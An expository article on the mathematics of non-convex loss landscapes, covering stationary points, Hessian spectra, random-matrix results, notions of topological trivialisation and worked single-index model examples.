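# Topological trivialisation of loss landscapes: when constraints on local minima imply that all of them are global

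## Loss landscapes, stationary points and the high-dimensional setting

A loss landscape is the surface obtained by plotting a machine-learning model's error against its parameters. Training moves the parameters downhill on this surface, usually by some version of gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step in the direction of steepest decrease. For most models the surface is not convex. It can have several valleys, and a method that only goes downhill may settle in one whose floor is well above the lowest point of the surface. In some problems with many parameters, however, the bad valleys disappear once there is enough data. Physicists and mathematicians call this topological trivialisation, because the landscape then has few flat points beyond those it must have.

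Ma (2021) notes in *Why Do Local Methods Solve Nonconvex Problems?* that finding the global minimum of an arbitrary polynomial is NP-hard even at degree four. Any guarantee of finding it efficiently therefore has to rely on special features of the problem.

The landscape exists in two versions. Suppose the data are n pairs of an input $x_i$ and a label $y_i$, and $\ell(\theta;x,y)$ is the loss of a model with parameters θ on one pair. The empirical risk is the average over the samples actually held, and the population risk is the expectation over the distribution that produced them:

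$$\hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell(\theta;x_i,y_i),\qquad R(\theta)=\mathbb E\,\ell(\theta;x,y).$$

Training minimises the first. The second is what training would minimise if data were unlimited, and it is usually much smoother.

### Two local tests

The gradient of a function is the vector of its first derivatives, and a stationary point (or critical point) is a point where the gradient is zero. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures of the surface. At a stationary point, a step of small length t along a unit eigenvector with eigenvalue λ changes the function by about $\lambda t^2/2$. The index of a stationary point is the number of negative eigenvalues of the Hessian there. A point is a local minimum if no nearby point has a lower value, and a global minimum if no point anywhere does. A local minimum that is not global is called spurious.

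At any local minimum of a smooth function, the gradient must be zero, because otherwise a small step against it would lower the function. The Hessian must also have no negative eigenvalue, because otherwise a small step along the corresponding eigenvector would lower the function. These are the first-order and second-order necessary conditions. A stationary point that fails the second condition is called a strict saddle. This definition requires only a negative Hessian eigenvalue, so it also includes local maxima with negative curvature.

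An example from Ma's chapter, shrunk to two variables, has all of this in it. The task is to approximate a matrix M by a product $xx^\top$ of a vector with itself. With M diagonal, entries 2 and 1, and a convenient constant in front, the function to minimise is

$$g(x_1,x_2)=\tfrac14\left[(2-x_1^2)^2+2x_1^2x_2^2+(1-x_2^2)^2\right].$$

Its gradient has components $x_1(x_1^2+x_2^2-2)$ and $x_2(x_1^2+x_2^2-1)$. If both variables were non-zero, $x_1^2+x_2^2$ would have to equal 2 and 1 at once, so at least one variable is zero and only five stationary points remain. The Hessian is

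$$\begin{pmatrix}3x_1^2+x_2^2-2 & 2x_1x_2\\ 2x_1x_2 & x_1^2+3x_2^2-1\end{pmatrix},$$

which is diagonal at all five.

| Stationary point | Hessian eigenvalues | Index | Value of g | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | −2, −1 | 2 | 1.25 | local maximum |
| (0, 1) and (0, −1) | −1, 2 | 1 | 1 | strict saddle |
| (√2, 0) and (−√2, 0) | 4, 1 | 0 | 0.25 | global minimum |

The function is not convex, but any point that passes both tests is a global minimum. Ma proves the same for the best rank-one approximation of a symmetric matrix of any size with no negative eigenvalues.

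Adding the gentle slope $x_1/10$ to g is enough to make one of the two minima spurious. The minima shift slightly, to heights of about 0.39 and 0.11. The Hessian at the higher one still has two clearly positive eigenvalues, so the point passes both tests and is a local minimum. Both tests use only local information, so they cannot detect the deeper minimum on the other side.

The tests can also fail in a milder way, by admitting points that are not local minima. Ma's example is $x_1^2+x_2^3$ at the origin, where the gradient is zero and the Hessian has eigenvalues 2 and 0. The second-order condition holds, but the function falls as $x_2$ becomes negative. When the condition holds but an eigenvalue is zero, higher derivatives determine whether the point is a local minimum. A zero gradient guarantees a local minimum only when all eigenvalues are strictly positive. Ahmadi and Zhang (2020), in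 *Complexity Aspects of Local Minima and Related Notions*, report that for polynomials of any degree, the two necessary conditions can be checked at a given point in polynomial time, whereas deciding whether the point is a local minimum is NP-hard from degree four on, a result that goes back to Murty and Kabadi. Most of the theory therefore works with points that satisfy the necessary conditions, and treats local minima as a subset of them.

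### A hidden direction, a hidden network

To say anything about typical landscapes one needs a model of where the data come from. The simplest one in wide use is the single-index model, in which the label depends on the input only through its projection on one unknown direction:

$$y_i=\varphi(\theta^*\cdot x_i)+\text{noise}.$$

Here θ* is a vector of length one, called the signal, and φ is a scalar function called the link. The inputs $x_i$ are standard Gaussian vectors in d dimensions, meaning that their coordinates are independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1. If φ is the identity, the model is linear regression. If φ(z) = z², the model is a real-valued version of phase retrieval, in which a signal is recovered from measurements that have lost their sign. In that case θ* and −θ* produce the same labels, so there are at least two global minima.

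The learner picks a unit vector θ, and the loss compares the projection $z_i=\theta\cdot x_i$ with the true projection $z_i^*=\theta^*\cdot x_i$. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, write the empirical risk in this form, as the average of $\ell(z_i,z_i^*)$. The overlap $q=\theta\cdot\theta^*$ measures how close θ is to the signal θ*. It is 1 at the signal and 0 when θ is orthogonal to it. For Gaussian inputs and a fixed θ, each pair $(z_i,z_i^*)$ is a draw from a two-dimensional normal distribution with unit variances and correlation q, whatever the dimension d, so the distribution depends on θ only through q.

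A richer setting replaces the hidden direction by a hidden network. In the teacher-student set-up, as *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) describes it for one hidden layer, a teacher network with M neurons and fixed weights generates the labels, and training adjusts the weights of a student network with N neurons until its outputs match. Leaving out the bias terms, the student computes

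$$f(x)=\sum_{j=1}^N a_j\,\sigma(w_j\cdot x),$$

where σ is the activation function, the $w_j$ are the input weights and the $a_j$ the output weights; the teacher has the same form with its own M neurons. *Negative Dependence as a toolbox for machine learning* (2025) takes the student to be at least as wide as the teacher and trains it on the squared error. With the same activation and no label noise, such a student can reproduce the teacher exactly. The global minimum is then zero, known in advance, and any local minimum with a positive loss is spurious. Swapping two neurons of the student leaves its output unchanged, so global minima come in many copies. A single-index model is the case of one neuron on each side.

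One technical point recurs whenever θ must have length one. Only directions tangent to the sphere are then available, so both local tests need a spherical gradient and Hessian. The spherical gradient is the part of the ordinary gradient orthogonal to θ. The Hessian acquires an extra term, because a path along the sphere bends inwards: if the loss increases with the length of θ, the bending lowers it. For the single-index risk, Maillard and colleagues obtain

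$$\mathrm{Hess}\,\hat R(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n \ell''(z_i,z_i^*)\,\tilde x_i\tilde x_i^\top-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n z_i\,\ell'(z_i,z_i^*)\Big)I,$$

where $\tilde x_i$ is the part of $x_i$ orthogonal to θ, the primes denote derivatives in the first argument, and I is the identity on the tangent directions. The Hessian is thus a weighted sum of n random rank-one matrices, plus a shift. For a non-convex loss some of the weights can be negative, and whether negative eigenvalues result is a question about random matrices.

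### When n and d grow together

Classical statistics keeps the number of parameters d fixed and lets the number of samples n go to infinity, so the empirical landscape converges to the population landscape. The results on trivialisation mostly concern a harder regime, in which n and d both go to infinity while the sample ratio α = n/d stays fixed. Sampling noise does not average out in this regime, and the landscape depends on α. Montanari and Zhou (2026), in *Replica Symmetry Breaking and Algorithmic Thresholds in Empirical Risk Minimization*, remark that current AI practice favours this scaling, with model size growing in proportion to the data. By their account, earlier results suggest that there is a critical α above which the best fit is unique, correlates with the signal and can be found by efficient algorithms. For some models that critical value may be zero or infinite.

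Drawings of hills and valleys are a poor guide to landscapes in high dimensions, where two random directions are almost at right angles. *Visualizing the Loss Landscape of Neural Nets* (2017) gives the expected size of their cosine in d dimensions as roughly $\sqrt{2/(\pi d)}$, which is 0.008 for d = 10,000. A randomly initialised θ therefore has almost no overlap with the signal, and the same is true of nearly every point on the sphere.

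The proportion of stationary points that are minima also changes with dimension. A minimum needs positive curvature in every independent direction, so if the signs of the curvatures were independent coin tosses, a quarter of stationary points would be minima in two dimensions and about one in 10³⁰ in a hundred. Real Hessian eigenvalues are not independent, and they shift upwards as the loss gets lower, but for random Gaussian functions, local minima at high loss are still exponentially rare compared with saddles. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) argued this in bringing the physics to neural networks. However, the number of stationary points of a rugged landscape typically grows exponentially with the dimension, as Ros and Fyodorov (2022) point out in *The high-dimensional landscapes paradigm*. A tiny fraction of an exponentially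 large number can itself be exponentially large, so the coin-toss argument alone cannot rule out bad minima.

Plotting a random slice of the landscape doesn't reliably reveal a saddle either. Böttcher and Wheeler (2022), in *Visualizing high-dimensional loss landscapes with Hessian directions*, took a test function with a saddle that curves upwards in 1,000 directions and downwards in hundreds of others, and sliced it along 10,000 random pairs of directions. Only about 0.5% of the two-dimensional slices looked like a saddle. The expected curvature along a random Gaussian direction is the sum of the Hessian's eigenvalues, so a modest majority of positive eigenvalues hides the negative ones. They found the same effect in ResNet-56, an image classifier with 855,770 parameters. At the point where training had stopped, the smallest and largest Hessian eigenvalues were −16.4 and 5,007.9, so the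 point was a saddle, but random slices through it looked like a bowl.

### Bulk, edge and outlier

What one needs instead is the whole set of eigenvalues, the spectrum, and for large random matrices this is surprisingly predictable. Take the plainest case of the Hessian above, with all weights equal to one and no shift. This is $\frac1n\sum_i x_ix_i^\top$, the sample covariance matrix of the inputs and also the Hessian of least-squares linear regression. Its expectation is the identity, whose eigenvalues all equal 1. Each entry of the matrix does converge to the corresponding entry of the identity, but the eigenvalues do not converge to 1. They fill an interval with a smooth density, the Marchenko–Pastur law, which *Generalization Error of Generalized Linear Models in High Dimensions* (2020) states in a form equivalent, for α > 1, to

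$$\rho(\lambda)=\frac{\alpha\sqrt{(\lambda_+-\lambda)(\lambda-\lambda_-)}}{2\pi\lambda},\qquad \lambda_\pm=\left(1\pm\frac1{\sqrt\alpha}\right)^2.$$

With four samples per parameter, α = 4, the eigenvalues spread from 0.25 to 2.25. Even at α = 100 they range from 0.81 to 1.21. The continuous part of the spectrum is called the bulk, and its end points are called the edges. If sampling noise can move a curvature from 1 to 0.25, it can also push a smaller positive curvature below zero. This is how a finite sample can create minima that the population risk lacks or destroy ones that it has.

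The bulk of the Hessian spectrum depends on the loss. *Hessian Eigenspectra of More Realistic Nonlinear Models* (2021) reports that the spectrum for logistic regression looks much like a rescaled Marchenko–Pastur law, while the spectrum for phase retrieval looks very different.

A single eigenvalue can also lie outside the bulk. Such an outlier typically comes from a low-rank component, often called a spike, and in single-index models the signal produces one. *Convex Basins in Single-Index Model Loss Landscapes* (2026) shows that, when the length of θ is not fixed, the population Hessian of the squared loss at θ* is a multiple of the identity plus a rank-one term along θ*. For the link z², the curvature is 12 along the signal and 4 in every direction orthogonal to it.

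A spike is visible in the sample only if it is strong enough. Let the inputs have variance 1 in every direction except one, where it is 1 + s. For s below a threshold, the top of the spectrum stays where it would be without the spike, and the leading eigenvector is asymptotically orthogonal to the spike. Above the threshold, one eigenvalue leaves the bulk, and its eigenvector points partly along the spike. This is the BBP transition, named after Baik, Ben Arous and Péché, though physicists had encountered it earlier in disordered magnets. *Asymptotics of ultra-high-dimensional generalized spiked sample covariance matrix* (2026) gives the threshold as the square root of the aspect ratio, $s=\sqrt{d/n}$, which is 0.5 at α = 4. A spike of 0.4 therefore produces no outlier. For a spike of 1, the formula in *Empirical Analysis of the Hessian of Over-Parametrized Neural Networks* (2017) puts the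 outlier at 2.5, just above the bulk's edge at 2.25.

In the standard cases, the eigenvector's overlap with the spike grows smoothly from zero. *Discontinuous BBP transitions* (Bocchi, Biroli and colleagues, 2026) showed that the overlap can instead jump when the density of eigenvalues falls to zero faster than linearly at the edge. Its examples include weighted covariance matrices, the family that includes the Hessian of a single-index model.

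For a loss landscape, the lower edge of the Hessian spectrum matters most, because a stationary point with a negative eigenvalue is not a minimum. Suppose the bulk of the spectrum at a stationary point lies entirely above zero, but the signal pulls one outlier below zero. A count based on the bulk will include the point as a minimum, although it is a strict saddle with a descent direction towards θ*. Gradient descent can escape along that direction, even though one eigenvalue among d has a negligible effect on the spectral density.

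*On Nonconvex Optimization for Machine Learning* (2019) includes the proposition that if all local minima are global and all other stationary points are strict saddles, then every point with zero gradient and no negative curvature is a global minimum. An algorithm that finds such a point has therefore solved the problem. The proof takes one line, and the difficulty is in determining which problems satisfy the hypothesis. The matrix example satisfied it, but the hypothesis failed once the function had a slight slope.

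## What it means for a landscape to be trivial

A landscape is called benign if it satisfies the hypothesis of that proposition, which is that each stationary point is either a global minimum or a strict saddle. Wang, Díaz and Jiang (2026), in *Benign population landscapes do not transfer to empirical risk minimization*, describe this geometry as the working explanation for why simple iterative methods succeed on non-convex problems. "Trivial" is a looser word. Depending on the author, it refers to the number of stationary points, to their agreement with those of the population risk, or to an average over random datasets. These properties are not equivalent, since a function's only stationary point can be a bad minimum, and a function with thousands of stationary points can have no bad minimum.

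### The fewest stationary points a space allows

Morse theory relates the shape of a space to the stationary points of functions on it, which is why physicists such as Ros and Fyodorov speak of a landscape's "topology" when they count these points. The standard theory covers Morse functions. *Phase transitions and configuration space topology* defines these as functions whose stationary points are all non-degenerate, meaning that the Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any of them.

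A smooth function on a sphere has at least two stationary points, because it reaches a highest and a lowest value. The height above the equator has only these two. Sellke and Huang (2023) note in *Strong Topological Trivialization of Multi-Species Spherical Spin Glasses* that a Morse function on a product of r spheres has at least $2^r$. In flat space, a function that grows in every direction can have just one. Symmetry raises the minimum number. In phase retrieval, the loss is the same at θ and −θ, so it is really a function on the lines through the origin. Morse theory then requires at least 2d stationary points on the unit sphere in d dimensions, so the count there should be compared with 2d rather than two.

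If a function on the sphere has exactly two stationary points and both are non-degenerate, the landscape is benign: one point is the global minimum, and the other is the global maximum, where all curvatures are negative. The converse fails, and the model for which Fyodorov and Le Doussal (2013), in *Topology trivialization and large deviations for the minimum*, used the term shows how. They studied the energy

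$$E(x)=-\tfrac12 x^\top Hx-h\cdot x$$

on the sphere of radius √d, where H is a symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries and h is a random vector whose components have standard deviation σ. In physics this is the simplest spherical spin glass, a model of a disordered magnet, and h is the magnetic field.

When h = 0, the landscape has 2d stationary points, which are the eigenvectors of H, each with two signs. Only the pair for the largest eigenvalue are minima, and both have the same energy, so the landscape is benign.

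With a field, x is stationary when $Hx+h=tx$ for some number t. Solving for x and imposing its length gives

$$d=\sum_{j=1}^d\frac{(h\cdot e_j)^2}{(t-\lambda_j)^2},$$

where $\lambda_j$ and $e_j$ are the eigenvalues and unit eigenvectors of H. Each real solution t gives one stationary point. The right-hand side is infinite at every eigenvalue and dips in the gaps between them. If the field is weak, every dip goes below d, so each of the d − 1 gaps contains two solutions. One more lies below the smallest eigenvalue and one above the largest, which makes 2d again. A stronger field lifts the dips above d, and the solutions in the gaps disappear in pairs. The outer two always remain, and they are the maximum and the minimum.

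Fyodorov and Le Doussal found that the mean count stays of order d while σ is of order $d^{-1/2}$, becomes a finite number when σ is of order $d^{-1/6}$, and tends to two for stronger fields. Mehta, Hauenstein and colleagues (2014) confirmed this numerically in *Energy Landscape of the Finite-Size Mean-field 2-Spin Spherical Model*, using 100,000 random instances per setting for most sizes.

As the field grows, the mean number of stationary points keeps falling, but the landscape goes from benign to not benign and back to benign. With no field, the two lowest points are tied, so both are global minima. A weak field breaks the tie, so one becomes a spurious minimum, only slightly higher than the other. A strong field removes that spurious minimum.

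Fyodorov (2013), in *High-Dimensional Random Fields and Random Matrix Theory*, extended the idea to more rugged spin glasses and used "topology trivialisation" to mean a drastic reduction in the number of stationary points, which in those models is exponentially large before the transition. Ros and Fyodorov place the transition where the complexity Σ, the exponential growth rate of that number, drops from a positive value to zero.

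### Agreement with the population risk

Montanari and Saeed (2026), in *Topological trivialization in non-convex empirical risk minimization*, generalise the term using the population risk, which a machine-learning loss has but a spin glass does not. They use "topological trivialisation" to mean that, with high probability, the stationary points of the empirical risk correspond one-to-one with those of the population risk, and corresponding points have the same index. For the spin-glass usage they cite Fyodorov and Nadal (2012), whose *Critical Behaviour of the Number of Minima of a Random Landscape* counts minima but does not use the phrase.

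A landscape that is trivial in this sense can still have many minima. If the population risk has ten minima, a trivial empirical risk also has ten, and only the extra stationary points due to sampling noise are gone. Mei, Bai and Montanari (2017), in *The Landscape of Empirical Risk for Non-convex Losses*, had already proved such a correspondence for smooth losses with p parameters. Their result requires the sample size n to be at least of order p log p, and the Hessian eigenvalues at the population risk's stationary points to be at least a fixed distance from zero.

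The correspondence preserves bad minima along with good ones, so it makes the empirical risk benign only if the population risk is benign. Even a benign population risk may not be enough if it has two global minima. The correspondence then guarantees two minima in the empirical risk, but not that they are equally low, because sampling noise can tilt the surface as the slope $x_1/10$ did in the matrix example. A symmetry that exchanges the two minima keeps them level if the empirical risk shares it. Mei and colleagues treat a mixture of two equally likely Gaussian clusters with unknown centres, where swapping the two estimated centres leaves the empirical risk unchanged, so both of its minima are global. The problem doesn't arise when the population risk has a single minimum, because the empirical risk then has only one too.

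### Average counts and typical datasets

In the proportional regime, with α = n/d fixed, most results come from counting. Let N(A) be the number of local minima that have some property A, for instance an overlap with the signal between 0.2 and 0.3. The annealed complexity of these minima is

$$\Sigma_{\rm ann}(A)=\lim_{d\to\infty}\frac1d\log\mathbb E\,N(A).$$

If the complexity of minima with property A equals −c for some positive c, their expected number shrinks like $e^{-cd}$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that at least one exists is no larger than this expected number, so typical datasets have none. Restricting the count to minima with property A is essential, because if every dataset has at least one minimum, the expected total is at least one and the complexity of all minima together cannot be negative. "Negative complexity" therefore always refers to a restricted set of minima,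 usually those away from the signal.

A positive annealed complexity does not prove that typical datasets have bad minima. Suppose a dataset has $e^{2d}$ bad minima with probability $e^{-d}$ and none otherwise. The average number is $e^{d}$, yet almost every dataset has none. Asgari, Montanari and Saeed (2026) warn against this inference in *Local minima of the empirical risk in high dimension*. The quenched complexity, which averages the logarithm of the count, describes typical datasets but is usually harder to compute.

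A landscape with zero complexity can still have many stationary points. A count of $e^{\sqrt d}$ has complexity zero, and for d = 10,000 that is about $10^{43}$. Fyodorov and Nadal obtained a sharper result for a random Gaussian function added to a parabolic bowl. Once the bowl's curvature exceeds a critical value, the mean number of minima tends to 1. Since the bowl guarantees at least one minimum, the probability of two or more is at most the mean minus one, which tends to zero. For spin glasses on r spheres, Sellke and Huang proved that the number of stationary points is exactly $2^r$ with high probability strictly inside the phase where the annealed complexity of all stationary points is zero. On the other side of the threshold, typical landscapes contain exponentially many well-separated points with very small gradients, so the annealed threshold in that model marks a change in typical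 landscapes, not just in rare ones. They leave open whether exponentially many exact stationary points typically exist there.

Asgari and colleagues introduced a property suited to learning problems, rate trivialisation. It describes a parameter vector θ by two distributions. One, $\hat\mu(\theta)$, records the pairs of coordinates $(\theta_j,\theta^*_j)$, suitably scaled, over all d positions. The other, $\hat\nu(\theta)$, records the projections $\theta\cdot x_i$ and $\theta^*\cdot x_i$ together with the label noise, over all n samples. A rate function Φ bounds the probability that any local minimum has its statistics in given sets $\mathcal A$ and $\mathcal B$:

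$$\mathbb P\big(\text{some local minimum has }\hat\mu\in\mathcal A,\ \hat\nu\in\mathcal B\big)\le \exp\Big(-n\inf_{\mathcal A\times\mathcal B}\Phi+o(n)\Big).$$

Rate trivialisation holds if Φ is never negative and vanishes at only one pair $(\mu_\star,\nu_\star)$. The statistics of every local minimum must then converge to that pair. Montanari and Saeed prove this for certain non-convex losses at large enough α. In both papers Φ comes from an upper bound on the expected number of minima, so in practice rate trivialisation means that the annealed complexity is negative for every pair of statistics except one.

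The training loss is an average over $\hat\nu$ and the squared estimation error is an average over $\hat\mu$, so all local minima have the same training loss and estimation error, up to a difference that vanishes as n and d grow. The minima may still be different points. For example, suppose every coordinate of the signal is $1/\sqrt d$. A vector whose first half of coordinates are $2/\sqrt d$ and the rest zero has the same coordinate statistics as the vector with those halves exchanged, but the two are a distance 2 apart. The definition allows two minima to be related in this way, with slightly different training losses. Montanari and Saeed expect the minimiser to be unique in such cases but do not prove it.

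Conversely, a benign landscape need not satisfy rate trivialisation. In phase retrieval, the minima near θ* and −θ* have equal losses but opposite overlaps, so no single pair of distributions can describe both. Rate trivialisation could hold only if θ and −θ were treated as the same point.

| Property | What follows from it | Under what condition |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two stationary points on a sphere | Benign landscape | Both are non-degenerate |
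| Benign landscape | No limit on the number of stationary points or of global minima | None |
| Empirical and population stationary points correspond, with the same index | Benign empirical risk | The population risk is benign, the empirical risk attains its minimum, and any tied minima stay level in the sample |
| Negative annealed complexity of minima with property A | Typical datasets have no minimum with property A | None |
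| Negative annealed complexity for all statistics away from one pair | Rate trivialisation | The bound on the growth rate is uniform outside any neighbourhood of the pair |
| Rate trivialisation | All local minima have nearly equal loss | They lie in the region that the bound covers |

### From constraints to a global minimum

Most proofs that a landscape has no bad minima never compare a local minimum with the global one directly. They have three premises about some region K of parameter space:

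1. The loss attains its lowest value over K at some point of K.
2. Every local minimum in K, including that lowest point, satisfies certain constraints.
3. All points of K that satisfy the constraints have the same loss.

The lowest point in K is a local minimum, so its loss is the one value that the constraints allow. Every other local minimum in K has the same loss and is therefore also global in K. In the matrix example, requiring zero gradient allows three loss values, 1.25, 1 and 0.25. Also requiring a non-negative Hessian leaves only 0.25, so the argument applies. If the constraints fix the loss only to within ε, every local minimum is at most ε above the global one. Rate trivialisation provides only this weaker guarantee, with an ε that tends to zero.

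Existence of a lowest point looks like a formality, and on a sphere it is one. In flat space it can fail even when everything else is perfect. Take

$$f(x,y)=x^2(1+y)^3+y^2.$$

The derivative of $f(x,y)=x^2(1+y)^3+y^2$ in $x$ is $2x(1+y)^3$, which vanishes only if $x=0$ or $y=-1$. The derivative in $y$ is $3x^2(1+y)^2+2y$, which vanishes at $x=0$ only if $y=0$, and equals $-2$ at $y=-1$. The origin is therefore the only stationary point. The Hessian there is twice the identity, so the origin is a strict local minimum, with value 0. The constraints on local minima therefore allow exactly one point and one loss value. But this minimum is not global, because $f(3,-2)=-5$, and along the line $y=-2$ the function equals $4-x^2$, which has no lower bound.

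There is no saddle between the valley at the origin and the lower ground, even though any path between them must cross the line y = −1, where the function equals 1. The pass is instead at infinity. At x = 100 there is a point with y ≈ −0.992 where the derivative in y is zero and the derivative in x is only about 0.0001, and similar points at larger x have a still smaller gradient. A count of exact stationary points does not include these nearly stationary ones.

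Restricting the problem to a disc does not always make the argument sound. The argument works on the unit disc around the origin, because f is never negative there. On a disc of radius 4, f has a lowest point, but it lies on the boundary, where the gradient need not vanish, so the second premise fails. A proof on a bounded region must either account for minima on the boundary or show that there are none.

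The same issue arises with losses used in practice. Montanari and Saeed apply their results to Tukey's loss, which stops growing once the prediction error exceeds a cutoff, so that outliers have limited influence. If θ is so far away that every error exceeds the cutoff, the empirical risk is constant around θ and as high as it can be, yet θ is a local minimum by the definition above. The theorem covers only minima in a bounded region where the loss still has an appreciable slope on the data, which excludes this plateau. To conclude anything about the whole space, one also needs to know that the global minimum lies in that region.

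The second premise depends on smoothness. Wang and colleagues give the example $-t^2+a|t|$, where $a$ is an average of $n$ independent standard Gaussian variables. The population version is $-t^2$, which has a maximum at $t = 0$. In a sample, $a$ is positive with probability one half, however large $n$ is. When $a$ is positive, $a|t|$ outweighs $t^2$ near zero, so the origin becomes a sharp local minimum. The usual derivative tests don't apply to this minimum because the function has no derivative there.

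When the data are random, the constraint has to hold at all local minima at once with high probability. Showing that it holds with high probability at each fixed θ is not enough, because the local minima depend on the sample and there are infinitely many candidates. Counting the minima that violate the constraint addresses this problem. If their expected number tends to zero, then by Markov's inequality the probability that any exist also tends to zero.

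The third premise concerns loss values, not points. The function $(|\theta|^2-1)^2$ has gradient $4(|\theta|^2-1)\theta$, so its stationary points are the origin and the entire unit sphere. At the origin all curvatures are −4. On the sphere one curvature is 8 and the rest are zero. When d is at least two, the function has infinitely many minima and is not Morse, but all the minima are global, with value 0, and the landscape is benign. A proof that required a unique solution would needlessly exclude this function. The tilted matrix example, by contrast, has only two local minima, but with different losses, so the constraints do not fix the loss and the argument does not apply.

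### Speed, flat regions and generalisation

A benign landscape can still be very slow to descend. The function $x^2/(1+x^2)$ has one stationary point, its global minimum at zero, but it flattens out far from zero. Gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with tiny steps, takes about 1,300 units of time to get from x = 10 to x = 1, and about 12.5 million from x = 100. Strict saddles can cause similar delays because the definition allows negative curvature of any size. With a curvature of −10⁻⁶, a small displacement from the saddle takes about 690,000 units of time to double.

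Sellke and Huang define strong topological trivialisation to exclude such cases. It requires that the number of stationary points be bounded, that the curvatures at each be neither too small nor too large, and that the gradient be small only near stationary points. Every stationary point other than the optimum must also have a fixed fraction of escape directions. Under these conditions, they prove that Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise, reaches its equilibrium distribution in time of order log d when the noise is weak enough. The spin glasses in which they found exactly $2^r$ stationary points have this stronger property.

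A trivial landscape does not guarantee that the global minimum performs well on new data. Least-squares linear regression with more samples than parameters has a convex loss and a unique minimum, so its landscape is trivial in the strictest sense. With Gaussian inputs and label noise of variance σ², the expected squared error of the estimate is about σ²/(α − 1). At α = 1.1 this is 10σ², so the estimate is poor even though the algorithm easily finds the global minimum. Rate trivialisation does determine the estimation error that all the minima share, whether it is small or large.

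## Single-index models with unlimited data

For a single-index model with Gaussian inputs, the population risk, which is the loss with unlimited data, can be worked out in full. If the learner knows the link φ, restricts θ to length one and uses the squared loss, the risk depends on θ only through the overlap q = θ·θ*. The landscape on a sphere in d dimensions therefore reduces to a curve over the interval from −1 to 1. If θ* is the north pole of the sphere, the overlap is a kind of latitude, the points with q = 0 form the equator, and −θ* is the south pole.

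### The loss as a power series

The tool for computing this curve is a family of polynomials suited to the normal distribution, the Hermite polynomials. In normalised form, the first five are

$$h_0=1,\quad h_1=z,\quad h_2=\frac{z^2-1}{\sqrt2},\quad h_3=\frac{z^3-3z}{\sqrt6},\quad h_4=\frac{z^4-6z^2+3}{\sqrt{24}}.$$

For a standard normal z, the mean of $h_j(z)h_k(z)$ is 1 if j = k and 0 otherwise. If φ(z)² has a finite mean, the link φ is therefore a sum $\sum_k c_kh_k$ with coefficients $c_k=\mathbb E[\varphi(z)h_k(z)]$. For instance, $z^2=1+\sqrt2\,h_2(z)$.

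The loss involves two different normal variables, z = θ·x and z* = θ*·x, with correlation q. The mean of $h_j(z)h_k(z^*)$ follows from the identity

$$e^{tz-t^2/2}=\sum_{k\ge0}\frac{t^k}{\sqrt{k!}}\,h_k(z).$$

Multiply this by the same identity in s and z*, and take the mean. Because tz + sz* is normal with variance t² + s² + 2tsq, the left-hand side becomes $e^{tsq}$, which is the sum of $(ts)^kq^k/k!$. Comparing the coefficients of $t^js^k$ shows that the mean of $h_j(z)h_k(z^*)$ is $q^k$ if j = k and 0 otherwise. Expanding the square in the loss then gives

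$$L(q)=\mathbb E\big[(\varphi(z)-\varphi(z^*))^2\big]=2\sum_{k\ge1}c_k^2\,(1-q^k).$$

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) proves this formula for links that are differentiable almost everywhere, with a derivative that grows at most polynomially. Independent label noise with mean zero adds only its variance to the loss, so the shape of the landscape doesn't change.

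### Stationary points and their curvatures

On the sphere, the gradient of the loss is $L'(q)(\theta^*-q\theta)$, and the Hessian on the tangent directions is

$$L''(q)\,(\theta^*-q\theta)(\theta^*-q\theta)^\top-q\,L'(q)\,I.$$

The gradient vanishes at the two poles and at every latitude where L′(q) = 0. At such a latitude, the Hessian has eigenvalue $L''(q)(1-q^2)$ in the direction of θ*, and its other d − 2 eigenvalues are zero because the loss is constant along the latitude.

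Between the equator and the north pole there are no stationary points at all. Each term of $L'(q)=-2\sum_k k\,c_k^2q^{k-1}$ is zero or negative for positive q, and at least one is negative unless φ is constant. From any start in the northern hemisphere, gradient flow on the population risk therefore leads to θ*, where every curvature equals $2\sum_k k\,c_k^2$. If there is a bad minimum, it is in the southern hemisphere. At the south pole every curvature equals

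$$L'(-1)=2\sum_{k\ \rm even}k\,c_k^2-2\sum_{k\ \rm odd}k\,c_k^2,$$

and the loss is four times the sum of the odd $c_k^2$. The south pole is thus a spurious minimum whenever the link has an odd part but the even part has the larger weighted sum.

If $c_1=0$ and $c_2\ne0$, the loss has zero slope at the equator and curvature $-4c_2^2$ towards θ*. Every point on the equator is then a non-isolated local maximum, which counts as a strict saddle in the broad sense. For the link z², the loss is 4(1 − q²) and this curvature is −8. Both poles are global minima, and the landscape is benign.

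Adding a small odd term, as in $\varphi=h_2+0.5\,h_3$, changes the loss to $2.5-2q^2-0.5q^3$. Its derivative is −q(4 + 1.5q), so the only stationary points are still the poles and the equator. The curvature at the equator towards θ* is −4, as it is for h₂ alone. At the south pole, however, the loss is 1 and all curvatures are 2.5, so −θ* is a spurious minimum. Half of all random starts lie in the southern hemisphere, and gradient flow on the population risk takes them to −θ*.

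A larger odd term does not remove the spurious minimum. For $h_2+h_3$ the minimum moves to the latitude q = −2/3, where an entire ring of points has loss 3.70. More generally, if the first non-zero coefficient after $c_0$ has an even index, the loss falls on both sides of the equator. The lowest point in the southern hemisphere is then strictly south of the equator, so it is a local minimum on the whole sphere. Its loss is zero only if it is the south pole and all odd coefficients vanish. In this case, therefore, the landscape has no spurious minimum exactly when the link is an even function.

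The link h₄ has no spurious minimum, but the second-order test fails to show it. The loss is 2(1 − q⁴), so both poles are global minima and the loss is highest at the equator. At the equator, L′ and L″ are both zero, so the gradient and the entire Hessian vanish. Since a zero matrix has no negative eigenvalue, these points satisfy the first- and second-order necessary conditions for a local minimum even though they are maxima. Ruling them out requires the fourth derivatives.

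| Link φ | Loss L(q) | Spurious minimum | The equator |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h_1$ | 2 − 2q | None | Not stationary |
| $h_1+h_2$ | 4 − 2q − 2q² | −θ*, loss 4 | Not stationary |
| $h_2$ | 2 − 2q² | None | Strict saddles (maxima) |
| $h_2+0.5\,h_3$ | 2.5 − 2q² − 0.5q³ | −θ*, loss 1 | Strict saddles (local maxima) |
| $h_3$ | 2 − 2q³ | None | Zero Hessian, neither minima nor maxima |
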